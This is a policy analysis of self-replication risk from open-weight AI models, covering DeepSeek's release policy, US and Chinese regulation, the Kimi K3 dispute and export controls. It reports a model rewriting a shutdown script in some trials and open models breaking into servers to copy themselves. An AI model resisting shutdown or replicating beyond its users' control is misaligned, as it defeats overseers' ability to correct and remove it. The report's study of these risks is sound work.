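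凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. Reducing a model's hacking ability is more practical than removing the ordinary server skills it needs to replicate. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced plans to reduce hacking ability in their advanced models. This would make it harder for a model to break into new machines but would not stop it from copying itself to a machine it could already use.

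### Testing a model without its guardrails

DeepSeek must test every model it plans to publish with the filters that protect its online service turned off, which may be its most useful rule for open weights. In a recent assessment, Concordia AI tested the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with and without guardrails from the provider. The model tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down in 40% of trials without the guardrails and 12% with them. A government that saw only the second result would underestimate the open version's tendency to resist shutdown by more than a factor of three. Resisting shutdown is not replication, but it would make a copy harder to remove.

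The consultancy found that the same model had only a "limited" ability to replicate or to deceive its creators, according to Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. DeepSeek paid for the work, but Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that the consultancy designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed on the fee in advance. These are good terms for a commissioned study and a clear improvement on an earlier internal evaluation of frontier risks. DeepSeek reportedly completed that evaluation without publishing the results (Chang and Hsiao, *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*).

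Testing a model without filters does not show what it will do after someone trains away its refusals. A low replication rate in such a test could mean that the model can't replicate or only that it usually declines to. DeepSeek's policy separates capability from propensity, so its evaluators have a reason to find out which explanation is correct. They could use OpenAI's worst-case method to do so.

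### Whether replication can stop a release

| Framework | Does it name replication? | Does it call for a test? | Can the result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Yes, as a threshold | Yes | Yes, until safeguards are ready |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Yes, as an ability beyond the checkpoint | Indirectly, through general software tasks | Not automatically |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Apparently not as a threshold | Not for a threshold | Not by itself |
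| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes, under autonomy | Yes, as part of autonomy | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes, as a research category | No fixed test before release | Only through another category, such as cybersecurity |
| Meta, 2025 | No | No | Only through cybersecurity |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes in the red zone, but only if a developer adopts the framework |
| DeepSeek, 2026 | Yes, by one press account | Yes for loss of control | Yes, at L2 or L3 |

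Anthropic and OpenAI, which removed replication from their thresholds, mainly sell access to closed models. Their decision is easier to defend for those models because the companies can withdraw or change them after release. OpenAI then used the same list of dangers for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that it could not withdraw or change after release. A framework that covers both kinds of release could keep replication as a research category for closed models but require a replication test before the company publishes any weights.

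## United States policy since 2025 and the dispute over Chinese open-weight models

No federal law in the United States requires developers to test a model for self-replication before publishing its weights. Since 2025 the Trump administration has encouraged open-weight releases. When officials considered restrictions in 2026, they focused on Chinese models.

### The AI Action Plan

The administration set out its policy in *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, July 2025). The plan supports open-weight models because startups can use them without depending on one supplier, organisations with sensitive data can run them privately, and scientists need access to weights for rigorous experiments. The administration also thinks open models could become global standards, and wants those models to be American. The plan leaves the decision to publish "fundamentally up to the developer".

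In 2024, NTIA had recommended monitoring open models and preparing to restrict them if necessary. Under the plan, its new job was to help persuade small and medium-sized businesses to adopt them.

The plan does not mention loss of control or self-replication. The dangers it names in frontier models are cyberattacks, new security vulnerabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. For models from rival countries, it adds foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model. It assigns most of the testing to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

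Some of the plan's proposals could still help against a replicating system. It calls for a military research programme that includes "AI control systems", and for agencies to prepare for AI incidents. But it justifies the control research on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, and does not discuss systems that escape. It also recommends that the government watch for unforeseen risks, but does not specify what evidence would justify restricting a release.

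### California's SB 53 and evading control

Two months later, on 29 September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which does list loss of control among the possible catastrophic dangers of advanced AI, along with hacking and biological attacks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The law applies to general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

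- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it under SB 53, because deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. The developer has little control over the model after publication, so the definition's reference to evading a user's control matters. An agent that copies itself from a company's server to a stranger's without being asked has evaded its user's control. A criminal's worm that spreads as instructed may not have, but the definition can still cover it because its break-ins would probably count as cyberattacks without meaningful oversight.

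The damage requirement is harder to meet. If cleaning up after each copy cost $5,000, it would take 200,000 copies to cause $1 billion in damage. A population that started with one copy and doubled every three days would reach that size in about 53 days if nobody removed any. A court might also have to decide whether infections on thousands of unrelated computers were a single incident.

Many of the models best suited to spreading are too small for California's law to cover. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 27 billion parameters, like the smallest one that replicated in the experiments by Air and colleagues, would need about 620 trillion tokens to reach the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, far more than developers have reported using. That threshold is ten times the EU's. The legislature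 acknowledged that models behind the frontier might become dangerous and need another law.

SB 53 requires developers of covered models to publish a safety framework and comply with it if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and reviews its assessments before deployment. The company must publish summaries of the assessments by the time it releases the model. If it has promised to withhold the weights of any model that can replicate itself, the law makes that promise enforceable. But the law doesn't require the promise, and a company could assess whether a model can evade control by testing for deception without testing for replication. It can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

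SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A harmless copy on a neglected server would meet neither condition. Members of the public can also report critical incidents, which is useful for open-weight models because the owner of an infected computer may notice a problem before the developer does.

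### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

The federal government came closest to restricting open models after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 matched the best American models in several areas, according to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting. It was also cheaper, and American companies were increasingly choosing Chinese models.

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported renewed momentum for a ban on advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered four measures in 2025. The Commerce Department could have put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off access for Americans without a licence, or used its powers over supply chains. The White House had considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for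 breaches, and security agencies had considered a public warning. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had stopped all four, but some of them had since left.

Axios' sources described concerns about cybersecurity and possible backdoors, but senior officials soon put more emphasis on theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, defended open models but objected to covert, large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model this way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for such theft.

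The cyber argument was weaker for Kimi K3. On 23 July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint evaluation that found the model's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models.

After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration changed course and concentrated on making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that the administration's framework for reviewing advanced models before release relies on companies to volunteer closed models, and states that it does not restrict open models after release. Officials were still negotiating separately over the use of Chinese models.

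### The companies' letter and Amodei's reply

Technology companies had published a letter against restrictions on 24 July. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed it that weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories.

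The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that dependence on a few providers means one failure can affect everyone. They name cyberattack as a danger and accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern, but they do not mention self-replication in the letter.

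The argument that open weights help defenders applies only partly to a replicating model. Researchers with the weights could learn how it spreads and design ways to detect it, and companies could use open models to find their own security flaws. But a replicating system would do best on unmaintained machines, whose owners are unlikely to use a model to protect them.

OpenAI's signature was somewhat surprising because, days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI had also told Axios that Chinese progress was no argument against openness, and wanted a national framework for evaluating new models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the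 White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights.

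His second concern was misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and "serious alignment problems", meaning that a model might act against people's intentions. He thought open models might be riskier here because developers can't easily monitor or withdraw them. But he thought stopping American businesses from using them would not help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones trying to cause harm. The same reasoning applies to someone who wants to release a self-replicating agent.

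Anthropic supported three other measures: tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei wanted the tests to cover cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He thought the tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part.

Amodei does not mention self-replication, and it is unclear whether the tests he proposes would include it. An alignment test would probably measure propensity, such as whether a model tries to escape when shown evidence that it will be replaced. Because anyone can retrain open weights, a mandatory test for them would also have to measure capability.

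The letter's signatories also differ from Amodei on timing. They favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while he wants tests to settle the question before release. A government that waited for demonstrated harm might get the evidence only after the weights were public, a difficulty NTIA recognised in 2024.

### The House chairs' report

In April 2026, before Kimi K3 appeared, two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open models. Their Republican chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results on 20 November and announced them in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

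Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers and uses Chinese models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The committees accepted that local hosting greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

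The chairs worried mainly about dependence on Chinese models. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee compare these models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion removing from American networks. They also accuse Chinese developers of stealing capabilities from American models, and warn that products built on a model inherit its developer's priorities and assumptions.

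The chairs were also concerned about cyberattacks. They cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete software exploits without help. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Someone could remove the Chinese model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. The chairs also describe breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

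These are cases of misuse, but the same hacking skills would help a model get onto new machines. A month before the report came out, Zhou and Freeman wrote that GLM-5.2, an earlier model from the same company, could complete a simplified form of replication on cheap devices. Neither the report's five headline findings nor the headings of its recommendations mention self-replication or loss of control.

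The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include a programme to build American open-weight models, systematic evaluation of Chinese ones, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The chairs also want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product.

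The bill of materials would probably help most against replication, although the chairs proposed it for another reason. A company that knows which models should be running on its computers can more easily recognise one that shouldn't be. The proposed ban would do less because it applies to authorised uses, and a copy that breaks into a server is running without authorisation.

Chinese industry experts called the committees' request for information from DoorDash politically driven and attributed it to American anxiety about losing technological dominance, according to *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

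### Openness and control in China

On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and sharing. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) disagrees with some observers who took this as unconditional support for open weights, because Xi's next point was that AI must remain secure and controllable. Xi ended by calling for better measures "to guard against loss of control".

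Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. He traces the language about open source to a 2017 national plan, before large language models existed. He also cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who notes that "control" in the speech means more than preventing AI from going rogue. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that Xi was thinking about self-replication, but escaped systems would be among the disasters he wants to avoid.

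Webster reasons that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, so it evidently considered the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open releases have benefited China by spreading its technology abroad and helping its startups attract investment and talent. They also let foreign users supply their own computing power while American export controls limit China's supply of chips.

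Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would change the Chinese government's mind, because it already monitors the internet so closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. A self-spreading model could pose that threat, since it could attack Chinese systems even if its developer were Chinese. For now, companies largely decide whether to publish their models, and DeepSeek's December policy is an example.

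### The dangers each side named

| Actor | Dangers named | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Cyberattack, weapons, backdoors, foreign influence | Not mentioned |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Weapons, cyberattack and other crimes without oversight, evading control | Named |
| Trump administration officials, July 2026 | Theft of capabilities, cyberattack, backdoors | Not in their reported remarks |
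| Companies' letter, July 2026 | Cyberattack, untraceable modified versions, dependence on a few closed models | Only the developer's loss of control over weights |
| Amodei, July 2026 | Authoritarian power, distillation, cyberattack, biological attack | Indirectly, as alignment problems |
| House chairs, November 2026 | Dependence, theft of capabilities, Chinese influence, cyberattack | Not in the headline findings |
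| Xi Jinping, July 2026 | Threats to security and controllability | Named |

Self-replication does not appear in the Action Plan, the definitions and duties in SB 53, the companies' letter or Amodei's statement. It is also absent from the officials' remarks that Axios reported and the lines of Xi's speech that Webster quotes. Nobody in the July dispute seems to have publicly cited it as a reason to restrict Chinese models.

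This is odd, because the evidence would have helped people who wanted restrictions make their case. In May 2026, Air and colleagues had shown open-weight models breaking into servers and installing themselves there. Every open model they tested came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and Airbnb uses models from that family.

One possible reason is that the argument would apply equally to American open models, which the administration wanted to promote. A model's country of origin matters a great deal for theft or foreign influence but has little bearing on whether the model can copy itself. Officials may also have thought that experiments on deliberately weak servers proved too little, which was NTIA's view of the evidence in 2024. Their public statements don't show which explanation is right, or whether they considered the subject at all.

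Kimi K3 was also a poor example of autonomous replication risk. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, so a copy would have few places to run. Small models can run on far more machines but attracted much less political attention.

### What restrictions can still do after publication

In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026). Export controls can thus be effective against a closed model, but a similar order about published weights could not cut off access to copies people had already downloaded. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published in Lawfare,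 Joe Khawam argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

Restricting access to computing power is the most promising way to limit a large replicating model, and cloud companies can do this by checking their customers. Chip controls act earlier, at the training stage. Amodei supports them partly because they make it harder for developers outside the reach of American law to train dangerous models. Neither measure would do much about small models.

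Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author wrote a recent CNAS report on Chinese models, also opposes a rushed ban and adds that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary. It proposes that CAISI test Chinese models quickly and publish the results, then set standards that American models would have to meet too. The Commerce Department could use the results to bar American companies from hosting particular models. The department has used the same powers against Kaspersky's antivirus software and Chinese connected cars.

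The article proposes tests for backdoors, hijacked agents, the removal of safeguards and agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions, but not for replication. Adding replication tests would be cheap. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation at CAISI. On the earlier assumptions, the computing for 718 replication attempts would cost at most about $46,000.

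Speed may be a bigger problem than money. According to the article, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If officials took the 11 months assumed earlier to confirm a dangerous ability in a closed model and make a rule, an equally capable open model would by then have been public for four to seven months.

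### Safer American open models

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Simon Hedlin (2026) cites that British estimate but opposes a ban. He argues that if American developers stopped releasing open-weight models, the rest of the world would use Chinese ones, which might be more dangerous. He wants the United States to develop safeguards that are hard to remove and ways to strip dangerous abilities from open models, then share both, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

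To pay for this, the government would promise tens of billions of dollars in total to developers whose open models met standards for performance and safety. Federal agencies that need to customise and host their own models would favour secure American ones. Closed laboratories could also sell American open-model developers the right to train on the outputs of closed models.

Safer models would reduce accidental replication more than deliberate replication. If businesses built their agents on models with little tendency to copy themselves, fewer agents would replicate unprompted. A person who wanted to release a self-spreading agent could still download the most capable model with weak safeguards.

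Hedlin also argues that the United States and China could more easily agree on safety standards if both had frontier open models, since each would be giving up something comparable. Self-replication might be a practical subject for such an agreement because evaluators in both countries can check whether a working copy of a model is running on another machine, even if they disagree about politics.
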